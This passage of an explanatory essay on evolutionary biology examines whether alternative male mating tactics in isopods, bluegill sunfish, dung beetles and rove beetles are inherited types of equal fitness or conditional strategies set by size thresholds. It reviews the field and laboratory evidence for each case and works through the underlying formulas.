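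The evidence for equal mating success is much stronger for gammas than for betas. The samples contained only 20 betas, so the range for betas runs from about a quarter of the alpha average to well above it. A real disadvantage of a third or even a half could easily have gone unnoticed.

Shuster and Wade also measured the opportunity for sexual selection, which is the variance in males' success divided by the square of the average. It sets an upper limit on how strongly selection can act through differences in mating. Differences between the morphs accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of it, and differences between males of the same morph accounted for the rest. This small share doesn't show equal success any more precisely than the averages do. Betas are so rare, and males of every morph vary so much, that the share would be below 1 per cent even if betas had only half the average success.

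Shuster and Wade also cited the fact that the alleles were in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, meaning that one-copy and two-copy carriers occurred in the proportions that random mating produces. They took this to mean that natural selection was not favouring any morph. But one round of random mating largely restores these proportions even if the parents' morphs had very different mating success. The result is more informative about survival, because the proportions could have shifted if many carriers of one allele had died before sampling.

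The morphs had equal average success over two years, but not equal success in every sponge. According to Saunders and Shuster's account of the earlier findings, betas and gammas that share a sponge with an alpha tend to be more successful than he is, particularly when the sponge holds many females. Success also depends on the number and type of other males present. Most alphas face no such competition at any given time. In the 1987 study, only 9 per cent of occupied sponges contained a beta or a gamma.

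### Why large groups of females let thieves in

Shuster and Wade (1991), in *Female copying and sexual selection in a marine isopod crustacean, Paracerceis sculpta*, found that females prefer to breed where other females already are and have no preference for particular males or sponges. This leaves some alphas with many females and others with none, which they argue creates a "mating niche" for betas and gammas.

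Shuster's 2008 chapter expresses the argument as a rule. Suppose there are as many females as males, and nearly all the males are alphas. Alphas then average one female each, however unevenly the females are spread. If the alphas that have any females average *H* of them, another male who enters one of these groups and fertilises a share *s* of the eggs gains the equivalent of *Hs* females. He does better than the average alpha when *s* is greater than 1/*H*. In groups of three females he needs more than a third of the eggs, and in groups of ten more than a tenth. He can fertilise far fewer eggs than the alpha in his group and still match the average alpha, because so many alphas have no females.

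In the field samples, alpha males averaged 1.52 mates, and those with at least one mate averaged 2.22. A male stealing fertilisations in a group of average size would therefore need about 68 per cent of the group's fertilisations to match the alpha average, which is a lot to take from a guarding male. In a group of six females, he would need about 25 per cent. The success of males that steal fertilisations in this species thus depends heavily on finding the larger groups.

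Betas and gammas do seem to look for receptive females. In Shuster's choice experiments, betas preferred sponges with many receptive females to sponges with few. Gammas preferred only alphas paired with receptive females and showed no interest in alphas whose females were already carrying young. Betas also preferred an alpha with no females to one whose females were carrying young, which Shuster could not explain. But a large group offers fewer chances to mate at any one time than its size suggests, because each female can mate for only about a day. Among 92 sponges with receptive females in the 1987 study, the median number of receptive females was one and the maximum was four. To benefit from a group of six, a beta or gamma may have to stay until several of the females have moulted.

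This explains how males that steal matings can get started, but not why they should inherit their type. A male that could become an alpha when females were spread thinly and a gamma when they were crowded would seem to do better than a male fixed as either. Shuster argues that flexibility is an advantage only if something in a young animal's surroundings predicts the mating opportunities it will meet as an adult. Without such a cue, a male that tries to adjust will often develop into the wrong type, and selection should favour inherited specialists instead. Shuster considers the isopod's mating system consistent with this, because mating opportunities vary widely and unpredictably from one generation to the next. Nobody appears to have tested whether young isopods lack a useful cue.

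### Gross's objections and later evidence

In 1996 Gross did not think that Shuster and Wade had established equal fitness. One of his objections was that nobody had measured paternity for every combination of males and females that might share a sponge. An error in the paternity shares would matter far more for betas and gammas than for alphas, since the smaller morphs get most of their matings in shared sponges.

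He also pointed out that the calculation ignored differences in how fast the morphs mature and how many die while dispersing. If 20 per cent of future alphas and 30 per cent of future gammas live long enough to reach a sponge, perhaps because gammas mature sooner, and adults of both morphs then have equal success, a newborn gamma can expect one and a half times as many offspring as a newborn alpha. The time an adult spends breeding also matters, because a monthly sample records only the females a male has when a biologist opens the sponge, and alphas apparently stay in one sponge through several broods. If gammas last only half as long in the wild, an adult gamma would have fewer offspring over its lifetime than an adult alpha, even if both had equal success on the day of sampling.

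Among the males that Shuster kept in 1987, survival did not differ significantly between morphs. But they were adults living in plastic cups with food and clean water, so we can infer little from their survival about the dangers of growing up on the shore or swimming between sponges. The Hardy-Weinberg result counts against very large differences in early deaths, but it can't show whether one morph matures faster.

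Saunders and Shuster (2019) tested only whether females have the same number of young with each kind of male. They gave each of 14 alphas, 14 betas and 13 gammas one to five females in succession, left each pair together for the 24 hours the female was receptive, and counted the young. They corrected for female body size because larger females had more young. The number of young per female did not differ significantly among the three kinds of male, and the males' later mates were as productive as their first.

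They also estimated that each additional mate added about 88 young to an alpha male's total, 80 to a beta's and 69 to a gamma's. These differences are well within the margin of error, although with so few males the experiment could have missed a modest disadvantage for gammas. Additional mates made no detectable difference to a female's total.

This supports using the number of mates to measure success in the field study. If gammas had fathered only half as many young per mate, their 1.37 mates would have produced far fewer young than an alpha's 1.52. But each male in the experiment had his females to himself, and the researchers decided how many he received. The results therefore cannot show how males divide paternity in a crowded sponge, which was Gross's concern, or how many mates each morph gets in the wild.

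Gross's remaining objection was that nobody had tested for frequency-dependent selection, without which two years of similar averages could be a coincidence. There are good reasons to expect such selection here. As gammas become more common, more of them must share the same large groups of females, and Shuster reported in 1992 that a male's fertilisation success evidently varies with how common the other morphs are. Shuster (2010), in *Alternative Mating Strategies*, also cites evidence that the proportions of the morphs fluctuate within months or even weeks, but fluctuation alone does not show that a morph does better when it is rare. Shuster acknowledges in the same chapter that biologists widely assume frequency-dependent selection in alternative mating strategies generally.

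Other biologists have been less cautious than Gross. *Sexual selection on population-level mating opportunities drives morph ratios*, the fig wasp study, calls the isopod a key example of inherited morphs with good evidence for equal average fitness. "Equal mating success" would be more accurate, and even that is uncertain for betas. Testing the missing mechanism directly seems feasible, because the animals breed readily in artificial sponges and genetic markers can identify the fathers. Researchers could vary the proportion of gammas while keeping the number of females constant, then see whether each gamma fathers fewer young as gammas become more common.

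## Bluegill sunfish: a textbook case of equal success that was revised

The bluegill (*Lepomis macrochirus*) is a sunfish of North American lakes and rivers. Its males either build nests or steal fertilisations from the males that do, and each male keeps to one tactic for life. Researchers have traced such differences to a gene or a stretch of chromosome in isopods and ruffs, but nobody has done so in bluegills. The case for equal success rested on a 1980 comparison by Mart Gross and Eric Charnov, who found that the share of males that become thieves roughly matched the share of eggs that thieves fertilise. The bluegill became a standard example of two kinds of male doing equally well. Better paternity data and experiments on young fish have since raised the estimate of the thieves' success.

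### Parentals and cuckolders

Most of this research comes from Lake Opinicon in Ontario, where a nest-building male, or parental, matures at about seven years. Gross (1982) describes colonies of 5 to 150 nests that lie almost rim to rim in shallow water. Each parental sweeps out a bowl in the lake floor with his tail. A school of females arrives, and over several hours they enter nests one at a time and release eggs. After they leave, the parental fans and guards the eggs, then guards the larvae until they can swim away. This care lasts about seven days, during which he does not leave the nest to feed (Gross and MacMillan 1981, *Predation and the Evolution of Colonial Nesting in Bluegill Sunfish*).

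A cuckolder matures at about two years old and never builds a nest. While he is small, he is a sneaker. He stays close to the bottom, darts into a nest while the pair is spawning, releases sperm and darts out. At four or five, when he is the size of a mature female, he becomes a satellite. He turns dark with vertical bars, as females do, and swims slowly into the nest. The parental male mistakes him for another female and lets him in.

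Bluegill satellites pass as females, but ruff satellites don't. The ruff's female mimic is the faeder, a male that inherits this tactic. A bluegill satellite starts mimicking females only as it gets older. When it is younger, it steals fertilizations by speed, without deceiving anyone.

Gross and Charnov (1980) had to show that these were separate careers and not stages that every male goes through. From 1976 to 1979, observers watched the colonies from towers in shallow water and by diving in deeper water. They sorted 72 spawning males at three colonies into parentals, sneakers and satellites by behaviour alone, then checked the categories on another 41 males, all of which fitted one of the three. Finally, they identified 148 more males by behaviour and caught them to determine their ages. The three kinds fell into distinct age groups, with sneakers the youngest and parentals the oldest.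 If satellites turned into parentals, some males should have been making the change at about age six, but there were no six-year-old males at the colonies.

*Alternative reproductive tactics and life history phenotypes* (Taborsky and Brockmann, 2010) cites a second population with different ages, in which satellites and parentals both breed at an average age of six. The satellites in that lake therefore aren't parentals that have yet to grow up.

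The change from sneaker to satellite is large, even though both belong to the same fixed life history. Partridge, MacManes and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Transcriptional Profiles of Male Alternative Reproductive Tactics and Females*, compared gene activity in the brains of spawning fish. They found 2,253 gene transcripts whose levels distinguished sneakers from every other group, including satellites, but only 14 that distinguished satellites from every other group. These counts are rough because each group had only four fish, but they suggest that a sneaker and a satellite can differ more in brain gene activity than a satellite and a parental do.

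### Comparing the share of males with the share of eggs

It's hard to follow individual bluegill from hatching to death and count their young. Gross and Charnov found a way round this that needs only two proportions. Let *q* be the share of young males that take the parental path, and let *h* be the share of all eggs that parentals fertilise in a breeding season. If there are *N* young males and *E* eggs, the average male on the parental path fertilises *hE*/*qN* eggs, and the average male on the cuckolder path fertilises (1 − *h*)*E*/(1 − *q*)*N*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *E* and *N*:

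fitness of parentals ÷ fitness of cuckolders = (1 − *q*)*h* / [*q*(1 − *h*)]

The ratio equals 1 when (1 − *q*)*h* = *q*(1 − *h*), which simplifies to *q* = *h*. Parentals and cuckolders do equally well when the share of eggs that parentals fertilise equals their share of the males that started out. *Competition and cuckoldry* (Cogliati, Balshine and Neff, 2014), which later applied the formula to midshipman fish, gives it in this form.

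The formula accounts for early death if *q* is the share of males at the point where the paths divide. Suppose 80 of 100 young males start on the parental path and 20 on the cuckolder path. Waiting until age seven is dangerous, so only 8 of the 80 live to build a nest, while 10 of the 20 live to sneak. If the 8 parentals fertilise 80 per cent of the eggs, each of them fertilises 10 per cent, and each of the 10 surviving cuckolders fertilises 2 per cent. A young male starting on either path can expect to fertilise 1 per cent of the eggs, so the two paths are equally good, although someone watching only the surviving males would judge parentals five times as successful.

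Putting the share of *breeding* males into the formula would repeat the watcher's mistake. In the example, parentals are 8 of 18 breeding males, or 44 per cent, and with *h* at 80 per cent the ratio comes out at 5. The difference can be large in real populations. DeWoody and colleagues (2000) cite Gross as reporting that in some populations as many as 85 per cent of breeding males are parasitic. The share of young males that become cuckolders is lower, because cuckolders start breeding years earlier and are more likely to survive to breed. To estimate the relative frequencies in Lake Opinicon, Gross therefore sampled males from the lake at large rather than relying on the colonies, using funnel traps and seine nets at six widely spaced sites between breeding periods.

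Estimating *h* from a single season also assumes that the population is steady, so that the males of different ages breeding that summer can stand in for one generation followed through its life. The parentals nesting in a given summer hatched at least seven years earlier, and the youngest cuckolders hatched two years earlier. If one year's brood largely failed, or if the share of males taking each path had shifted, *h* would be too high or too low for the current *q*.

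Gross and Charnov called their test preliminary and reported "qualitative agreement" with the model. Later researchers have generally cited it as a finding of equal fitness. But the formula is very sensitive to small errors when one path is much rarer than the other. A biology textbook from Macmillan gives the share of males that mature at two as about 20 per cent, which makes *q* 0.8. If parentals then fertilise 80 per cent of the eggs, the ratio of parental to cuckolder fitness is 1. If they fertilise 70 per cent, it is 0.58, which makes cuckolders 1.7 times as fit, and if they fertilise 90 per cent, it is 2.25. An error of ten percentage points in the share of eggs can therefore make either kind of male look much fitter than the other. In the late 1970s Gross was recording how often small males intruded into nests, which is an uncertain guide to how many eggs they fertilise.

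### What happens when cuckolders are common

A match between *q* and *h* might be a coincidence unless something pushes the population back towards it. Researchers had not tested for this in isopods or ruffs. In 1996 Gross knew of only two field studies of frequency-dependent selection on alternative tactics, one of them his own 1991 study of bluegill. He found that the average success of cuckolders first rose as their density at the colonies increased, then fell.

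Cuckolders' success falls at crowded nests because they compete with one another for the same eggs. The earlier rise may occur because a parental that chases one intruder leaves his nest open to the next. If a curve of this shape holds for whole populations, the mix of parentals and cuckolders can be stable only where the curve is falling. Suppose parental fitness stays near 1.0 and cuckolder fitness is 0.8 when cuckolders are 2 per cent of males, 1.3 at 10 per cent, 1.0 at 20 per cent and 0.7 at 30 per cent. A population with 10 or 30 per cent cuckolders will move towards 20 per cent, but one with 2 per cent will lose them altogether if the type is inherited.

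The result is good evidence for the kind of stabilising effect Gross wanted. However, it concerns the number of cuckolders at a colony, not their share of the males in the lake. Cuckolders could gather at some colonies and leave others nearly free, so their success at one colony is weak evidence of how they would do if more young males became cuckolders. Falling success also can't show that the two life histories are equally successful, because success can depend on frequency under a conditional strategy too.

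Gross knew bluegill very well, but he did not include them in his 1996 list of candidates for a fixed polymorphism. None of the breeding evidence he asked for was available for the species.

### How many eggs cuckolders fertilise

Philipp and Gross, in *Genetic evidence for cuckoldry in bluegill Lepomis macrochirus*, stocked experimental ponds with fish of known genotype and confirmed that cuckolders fertilise eggs in parentals' nests. The next question was how many eggs they fertilise.

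*Tactic-specific success in sperm competition* (Fu, Neff and Gross, 2001) combined field observations with genetic data and a mathematical model of paternity. When a cuckolder and a parental release sperm over the same eggs, the cuckolder fertilises more of them. Sneakers also do better in this competition than satellites, the older cuckolders that use disguise to get into the nest.

The sneakers' success is surprising because they have less sperm. *Sperm characteristics associated with different male reproductive tactics in bluegills* reports that a sneaker's milt holds about 16.5 million sperm per microlitre, compared with 11.5 million for a parental's. But researchers could strip so little milt from a sneaker that his whole ejaculate held only 32 per cent as many sperm as a parental's. Neff, Fu and Gross (2003), in *Sperm investment and alternative mating tactics in bluegill sunfish*,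 mixed equal volumes of milt from different males and found that fertilisation worked much like a raffle, in which a male's chances are proportional to his number of sperm. Parental sperm were better at fertilising eggs than an equal number of sneaker sperm, and they lived longer.

In a plain raffle, a male with 32 tickets against 100 wins about 24 per cent of the time. To win more than half the time, a sneaker must get over three times as large a share of his sperm to the eggs as the parental does, and somewhat more than that because the parental's sperm are better. He could do this by releasing his sperm closer to the eggs, or he could release more in the nest than a researcher can strip from him. Stoltz and Neff (2006), in *Sperm competition in a fish with external fertilization*, copied each type's usual distance and timing in the laboratory and again found that sperm number mattered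 a great deal, while the three types' sperm did not differ in swimming speed or tail length.

Success in these contests doesn't determine *h*, because a parental fertilises many eggs with no rival present. If cuckolders got into one spawning in five and fertilised 60 per cent of the eggs each time, they would fertilise only 12 per cent of all eggs. The formula requires the paternity of broods across a colony. Neff (2001), in *Genetic paternity analysis and breeding success in bluegill sunfish*, used DNA markers to measure how closely each parental in an entire natural breeding colony was related to the brood in his nest. From this he estimated the average breeding success of both kinds of male.

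Even data from a complete colony cover only the days on which it spawned. Lake Opinicon has four or five breeding periods in a season, and Neff and Clare (2008), in *Temporal variation in cuckoldry and paternity in two sunfish species*, found that cuckoldry in bluegill peaks in the middle third of the season. A mid-season sample would therefore overstate cuckolders' success over the whole season, while an early or late one would understate it. With *q* near 0.8, a modest bias is enough to change which life history seems to do better.

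### What parentals do about lost paternity

Fertilised eggs need a week of care from a male who may not be their father. Neff and Gross (2001), in *Dynamic adjustment of parental care in response to perceived paternity*, found that parentals lower their care when they detect lost paternity and raise it again if their paternity turns out to be higher than they first assessed. Neff and Gross tracked changes in each male's care as his brood developed, which helps rule out the alternative explanation that poor guards get cuckolded more often.

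Neff then altered the clues one at a time in two experiments, which the Macmillan textbook uses to teach experimental design. In one, he placed sneakers in clear containers near the nests during spawning, so that the parentals could see them but the sneakers could not fertilise any eggs. These parentals guarded their eggs less than other males did, but returned to normal care once the eggs had hatched. In the other experiment, Neff swapped some of the eggs between nests. This made little difference before hatching, but afterwards the males with swapped broods gave less care than other males. Parentals apparently use the sight of cuckolders to judge whether eggs are theirs, and smell to judge whether larvae are.

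If that is right, female mimicry may help a satellite get into the nest and also delay the parental male's suspicion. Seeing a sneaker gives a parental reason to suspect that some of the eggs aren't his, but if he mistakes a satellite for a female, he has no reason to suspect this until the larvae hatch. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have compared parental care after visits from sneakers and satellites.

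Reduced care should also count against cuckolders when researchers calculate fitness, because cuckolders' young are always in nests where the parental male lost paternity. For example, if cuckolders fertilise 40 per cent of the eggs in half the nests and none in the rest, they fertilise 20 per cent overall. If half the young survive in the nests without cuckolded eggs but only 40 per cent survive in the others, where the parentals have cut their care, cuckolders father about 18 per cent of the survivors. Counting eggs would therefore slightly overstate their success.

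### Young that grow faster

Other evidence points the opposite way, and the effect could be larger. In *Increased performance of offspring sired by parasitic males in bluegill sunfish*, Neff (2004) fertilised eggs from the same females in dishes, some with cuckolders' sperm and some with parentals' sperm. While the young were still living off their yolk, those sired by cuckolders grew faster and reached a larger size. The two groups had the same mothers and equivalent yolk, so the difference must have come from the fathers, and Neff concluded that it was genetic.

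Neff found a matching pattern in the lake, where the young leaving a nest were larger if cuckolders had fathered more of them. Size matters at this stage because the tiny predator *Hydra canadensis*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish, catches many young bluegill. He estimated that the extra size could make cuckolders' young up to three times as likely as parentals' young to survive this predator. *Hydra* is only one of the dangers they face, so this doesn't mean that three times as many reach adulthood.

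This may help to explain why, as Neff notes, females do not appear to discriminate against cuckolders and may even release more eggs when one is present than when they are alone with a parental male. A female risks poorer care for her brood but may get faster-growing young.

The formula must account for this, because *h* is a share of eggs and fitness depends on young that survive. If a cuckolder's young are *v* times as likely to survive as a parental's, the ratio must be divided by *v*. With *q* and *h* both at 0.8, and *v* at a modest 1.25, parentals have 0.8 times the fitness of cuckolders, even though the shares of males and eggs are equal.

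Neff and Lister redid the bluegill calculation in *Genetic life history effects on juvenile survival in bluegill* (2007). Cogliati and colleagues, including Neff, report that with improved paternity data and controlled breeding experiments, the calculation put the fitness of cuckolders above that of parentals. The revision seems better founded than the original result because it uses measured paternity and counts a difference between the young that nobody knew about in 1980. However, the formula is still sensitive to small errors, and the result also depends on how far an early advantage in the laboratory carries over to a lake. It is safer to conclude that cuckolders do at least as well as parentals than to rely on any particular margin.

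### Large yearlings become thieves

A cuckolder is smaller than a parental male, couldn't hold a nest against him, and gets into the parental's nest by dodging him or by disguise. This might suggest that the cuckolder was also undersized when young.

Cornwell and Neff (2026), in *Differential investment in growth and reproduction optimizes a life-history trade-off*, found instead that cuckolders are larger than parentals in the first two years of life, and that the difference is gone by the third. They conclude that large size at age one is a prerequisite for maturing early. Future cuckolders are among the biggest males of their age when the two tactics diverge, and they end up small because they put resources into breeding while parentals keep growing.

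Cuckolders' later growth fits the way their reproductive success varies with size. Success is highest for small sneakers and large satellites, and lower in between, where a male is presumably too big to slip in and too small to pass for a female. Cuckolders grow slowly from age one to three, as they mature and start to breed. From three to five they grow about as fast as parentals, which are still immature and put no energy into breeding. Cornwell and Neff interpret this later growth as a way of getting through the less successful middle sizes. A sneaker puts two years of growth into becoming a female mimic when it could have put that effort into sneaking, so mimicry doesn't look like a fallback for failed males.

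"The best of a bad job" describes these males poorly. Their average success appears to be at least as high as that of parentals, and they must grow well early to become cuckolders. If any male is making the best of a bad job, it may be the yearling that is too small to mature at two. He has to survive another five years before he can breed, and in the lake most such males probably die first. This is the arrangement with the payoff lines swapped, in which the stronger males steal, and it resembles what Gross suspected in coho salmon. However, nobody has shown that a small yearling would do worse as a cuckolder, or that a large one would do worse as a parental. Calling good early growth a prerequisite also doesn't explain why some large yearlings might still become parentals.

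A male's strength depends on when one measures it. A two-year-old cuckolder ranks high among males his own age but low at a nest that belongs to a seven-year-old. Models with a single status for each male, such as the one with fighters above *s* = 0.2 and sneakers below it, leave out this difference.

### Does unequal success prove a conditional strategy?

Cogliati and colleagues describe how researchers have usually interpreted the Gross–Charnov formula. Researchers infer a genetic polymorphism if the two life histories have equal fitness, and a conditional strategy if they don't. By this rule, the 2007 calculation changed the classification of bluegill from a genetic polymorphism to a conditional strategy.

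The rule is too simple. In the ruff, faeder males must do much better than other males to make up for the poor breeding of faeder females. The Gross–Charnov ratio compares only males. If genes that favour cuckolding reduced the fitness of daughters, cuckolders could have higher fitness than parentals year after year without becoming more common. A single estimate also can't show whether the population is at its balance point. Cuckolders might be ahead because their share is currently below that point and rising.

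The offspring data fit inherited types and a conditional strategy equally well. Something in a cuckolder's sperm makes his young grow faster, as would be expected if cuckolders were an inherited type. But if all males shared the rule "mature early if large at age one", males with genes for rapid growth would tend to become cuckolders and pass those genes on. Cuckolders would then have fast-growing young, and probably more cuckolder sons than parentals have, even though no gene separated the two kinds of male. Horned beetles and their sons present the same difficulty in telling the two explanations apart. Taborsky and Brockmann thought a switch at a threshold size was likely in bluegill, but noted that nobody knew how heritable the life histories were.

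A second difference between the young is harder to explain by growth. Hain and Neff (2006), in *Promiscuity drives self-referent kin recognition*, found that cuckolders' offspring can tell kin from non-kin by comparing other fish with themselves, and that parentals' offspring do not do this among their nestmates. The ability would be more useful to a cuckolder's young because most of their nestmates have a different father. But if every male carried the same rule and differed only in early growth, there would be no obvious reason for the ability to depend on the father's life history. Perhaps genes for self-comparison and early maturity tend to occur together, which would bring bluegill closer to having two inherited types.

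Results from rearing experiments are also mixed. Ehlinger, Gross and Philipp (1997) raised bluegill larvae to maturity in Illinois ponds that differed tenfold in average growth rate. Faster growth made males much more likely to mature as parentals within their first year, but the proportion that matured as cuckolders was roughly the same at all growth rates. If yearlings above a fixed size became cuckolders, the ponds with faster growth should have produced many more of them.

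A constant proportion of cuckolders would be expected if the tactic were inherited, but also if a male's path depended on his size relative to the other males around him. If the largest fifth of the males in each pond became cuckolders, the proportion would be the same in every pond, however big the fish were. Gross's definition of status allows for this dependence on relative size. The finding that cuckolders are large yearlings fits either explanation, because Cornwell and Neff compared fish that had already taken different paths and did not manipulate their size.

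Neff and Svensson (2013), in *Polyandry and alternative mating tactics*, responded to such problems by proposing a model in which genes and environment both influence a male's tactic. Buzatto, Hazel and Tomkins (2014) published a critical comment, *A theoretical muddle of the conditional strategy*, and Neff and Svensson (2014) replied. For bluegill, the mixed view seems the most reasonable at present, because early growth is clearly related to which tactic a male adopts, fathers pass on something relevant to growth, and nobody has shown that a single gene or a single shared rule determines the tactic.

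A breeding experiment could reveal more than another estimate of fitness. In an African cichlid, *Lamprologus callipterus*, large males gather snail shells for females to lay in, and dwarf males slip into the shells to fertilise eggs. Wirtz-Ocaňa, Schütz and colleagues (2013), in *Paternal inheritance of growth in fish pursuing alternative reproductive tactics*, reared young with the same mother and different kinds of father, and found that growth was inherited from the father. Neff used the same design in bluegill but followed the young only until they had used up their yolk, long before any male adopted a tactic. Researchers could rear such half-brothers together to maturity, feeding some more than others. If sons of cuckolders and sons of parentals became cuckolders equally often when they were the same size at age one, a shared rule would be the better explanation. If sons of cuckolders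 did so more often at every size, something beyond growth would have to be inherited. The experiment need not take seven years, since some parentals in the Illinois ponds matured in their first year.

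## Dung beetles, rove beetles and salmon: tactics set by a size threshold

The rearing experiment that has still not been done with bluegill is much easier with dung beetles. An *Onthophagus* larva grows up alone inside one ball of dung, so a researcher can change the adult's size by changing the larva's food supply. Douglas Emlen did this with *Onthophagus acuminatus*, a beetle that lives in Panamanian forests and feeds on howler monkey dung. On Barro Colorado Island, about half of the males have a pair of long horns, and the rest have stubs or no horns.

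### Food, size and horns

For *Environmental control of horn length dimorphism in the beetle Onthophagus acuminatus* (1994), Emlen varied the amount of food that larvae received and compared sons with their fathers. A son's horn length depended on his own body size, which the food had altered, and not on his father's horn length. The same was true in broods whose food Emlen did not alter. The heritability of horn length, the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences, was 0.006, effectively zero. In a sample of 500 wild males, horn length rose abruptly at a body width of about 3.35 millimetres.

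Breeding experiments on a second species, *O. taurus*, gave the same result. In *Proximate determination of male horn dimorphism in the beetle Onthophagus taurus*, a father's form did not predict his sons' horn length or body size. Brothers can therefore look very different. According to *Evolution and plasticity of morph‐specific integration in the bull‐headed dung beetle*, the two male forms are so distinct that biologists first described them as separate species.

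Gross reports that in the ground-nesting bee *Perdita portalis*, the food a mother leaves for a larva determines how large it grows. Large male larvae become flightless fighters with big jaws that mate inside the nest, and small ones become winged males that mate outside it.

Food quality also changes the body size at which a male beetle grows horns. In *Diet alters male horn allometry in the beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, males on a poor diet had longer horns at a given body size than their well-fed brothers. This would make sense if a male's rivals have usually eaten the same dung as he has. When all the beetles have fed badly, a medium-sized male is among the larger ones and may be able to guard a tunnel.

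A larva reaches its final size before its horns grow, because it has stopped feeding by then. Emlen, Hunt and Simmons (2005) report in *Evolution of Sexual Dimorphism and Male Dimorphism* that shortly before feeding ends, small males have more juvenile hormone in their blood than large males do. If the level is above a critical point, a brief pulse of a second hormone follows, and the tissue that could have become horns hardly grows. Females have the same pulse at the same time. Emlen and his co-authors suggest that hornless males evolved when the mechanism that already kept females hornless began to operate in small males too.

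An earlier experiment seems to have found the opposite. In *Hormonal control of male horn length dimorphism in the dung beetle* (1999), 80 per cent of small, normally hornless males grew horns when treated with juvenile hormone. Timing may explain the difference, because the treatment worked only after the larvae had stopped feeding. Whichever account of the hormone is right, the experiment shows that small males have the genes to grow horns.

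Some biologists doubt that development switches from one path to another. *Continuous phenotypic modulation explains male horn allometry in three dung beetle species* argues that horn length simply rises very steeply with body size, which would leave few males with medium-length horns, as a switch would. This matters much less for the tactics than for how horns develop, because males above and below a narrow range of sizes behave differently in either case.

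### Guards and sneakers underground

Emlen (1997), in *Alternative reproductive tactics and male-dimorphism in the horned beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, watched the beetles through glass-walled chambers under red light, which they cannot see. A hornless male usually gets past the guard by digging his own tunnel less than two centimetres from the female's, then turning sideways underground and breaking into hers. Of 24 such side tunnels, 16 entered her tunnel below the guard. He may also run in through the entrance while the guard is elsewhere, which worked in 8 of 27 attempts. Guards caught and evicted the intruder in 30 of the 43 entries Emlen saw by either route.

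Hornless males do not always sneak. When Emlen put single males into chambers with a female, all seven hornless males stayed in her tunnel and mated repeatedly, as did the five horned males. When a horned and a hornless male shared a chamber, the horned male guarded the tunnel and the hornless male dug side tunnels in all nine trials. A larva's food fixes a male's body for life, but the adult still adjusts his behaviour to his rivals. The ruffs in the German aviary were less flexible, since satellites and faeders did not take up territories when independents were absent.

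A larger body and longer horns both help in a fight. The larger male won nine of ten contests between rivals with equal horns. In 26 pairings of males of equal size, the male with longer horns was more likely to win when the difference in horn length was large. But horns scrape against tunnel walls, and in *O. taurus* males with short horns ran through tunnels faster than males of the same size with long ones. Growing horns also has drawbacks. Males with relatively long horns have smaller eyes, and in *O. taurus* the extra time needed to grow horns exposes larvae to deadly soil worms. A male too small to win fights would have these disadvantages and gain little from long horns.

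It is less clear how well sneaking works. When one male of each form competed, horned males had 9 of the 12 matings Emlen saw. But his chambers were too narrow for one side tunnel to reach several females' tunnels, which casts of natural tunnels showed is common. Emlen concluded that his methods could not measure the relative success of the two tactics. Counting matings would not be enough anyway, because a guarding male can dilute a rival's sperm by mating with the female again. *Testing for Differences in Metabolism Among Females and Dimorphic Males* notes that a horned male does this after seeing a hornless male mate with her. In 1996 Gross thought that the small males probably did worse on average, but he knew of no measurement of success at the switchpoint.

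Horned fathers also feed their young in some species. *Maternal and paternal effects on offspring phenotype in the dung beetle* reports that horned *O. taurus* males help provision the brood, and that the resulting dung balls are heavier than those a female makes alone. Offspring size depends largely on the amount of dung, so a horned father could have more horned sons because he feeds them better, without passing on any gene for horns.

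### Rove beetles that pass as females for a few minutes

*Leistotrophus versicolor*, a tropical rove beetle, gathers on dung, carrion and rotting fruit to catch flies and mate. Scientific American's *Female Mimicry in Rove Beetles* describes the fieldwork of Adrian Forsyth and John Alcock, who watched groups of about 20 beetles form at these sites. Large males maul small ones and throw them off. Forsyth and Alcock never saw the beetles mate anywhere else, so a small male driven off probably loses his chance to mate as well as his food.

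Some small males keep their place at the dung by behaving like females. When a rival approaches, the small male turns around and raises the tip of his abdomen, and the rival taps it with his head. The mimic then walks slowly forward, swaying his abdomen, while the rival follows and courts him. The mimic often leads the rival away from the dung and loses him. Sometimes the rival stops courting and bites, and the mimic runs or fights.

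Forsyth and Alcock saw three mimics catch flies in the extra minutes they gained, and seven others find and mate with a female while a deceived male was still courting them. Males used mimicry when they were already feeding or courting. To fight a rival, a male holding a fly would have to drop it to free his jaws, and a male courting a female would have to leave her. A male's choice of tactic seems to depend on what he stands to lose at that moment as well as on his size.

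Unlike the hornless dung beetle, a male rove beetle deceives his rivals. He falls back on mimicry when a stronger rival threatens to drive him off, and he can stop at any time. A faeder ruff or a beta isopod, by contrast, has a body suited to mimicry throughout its adult life.

It may also be the best of a bad job in the strict sense, because a small male who left the dung would apparently not mate at all. But the evidence is mostly observational. We can't infer from ten successful mimics how many others failed, and when Gross reviewed the species in 1996, nobody had measured the average success of mimics and fighters or looked for a switchpoint. He described a similar case in the pied flycatcher, whose young males are thought to gain better territories by having female-like plumage. They do less well than older males but were assumed to do better than males with no territory.

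### A threshold that differs from male to male

Gross's definition of a conditional strategy requires all males to share the same decision rule. In the environmental threshold model, males can share the same kind of rule but inherit different switchpoints, so one beetle might grow horns at 3.2 millimetres and another only at 3.5. *The status of the conditional evolutionarily stable strategy* uses this model to explain how conditional strategies evolve.

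*Genetic architecture of threshold reaction norms for male alternative reproductive tactics* (Lepais, Manicki and colleagues, 2017) describes the two parts of the threshold model. One is a trait such as body size, which varies with both genes and surroundings, and the other is an inherited threshold. In the beetle version, a male fights if his size exceeds his own threshold and sneaks if it doesn't.

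Suppose that male size averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and that food causes all of the variation. Thresholds average 9, with a standard deviation of 1, and genes cause all of that variation. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a male's size is unrelated to his threshold. His tactic then depends on a single number:

*D* = size − threshold

*D* averages 10 − 9 = 1. Variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the variance of *D* is 2² + 1² = 5 and its standard deviation is about 2.24. A male fights if *D* is above zero. Zero lies 1 ÷ 2.24 = 0.45 standard deviations below the average, and about 67 per cent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so about 67 per cent of males fight. Food accounts for four fifths of the variance in *D*, and the threshold genes account for one fifth.

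If every larva instead gets the same food and grows to exactly size 10, *D* still averages 1, but its standard deviation falls to 1 and about 84 per cent of males fight. The other 16 per cent have thresholds above 10. The males' genes are the same as before, but inherited differences in threshold now fully explain which males fight.

The resemblance between fathers and sons changes too. If thresholds come equally from both parents, and fighters and sneakers mate with similar females, the model gives these figures:

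| Food supply | Males that fight | Genes' share of the variance in *D* | Sons of fighters that fight | Sons of sneakers that fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 67% | One fifth | 69% | 63% |
| The same for all | 84% | All | 89% | 61% |

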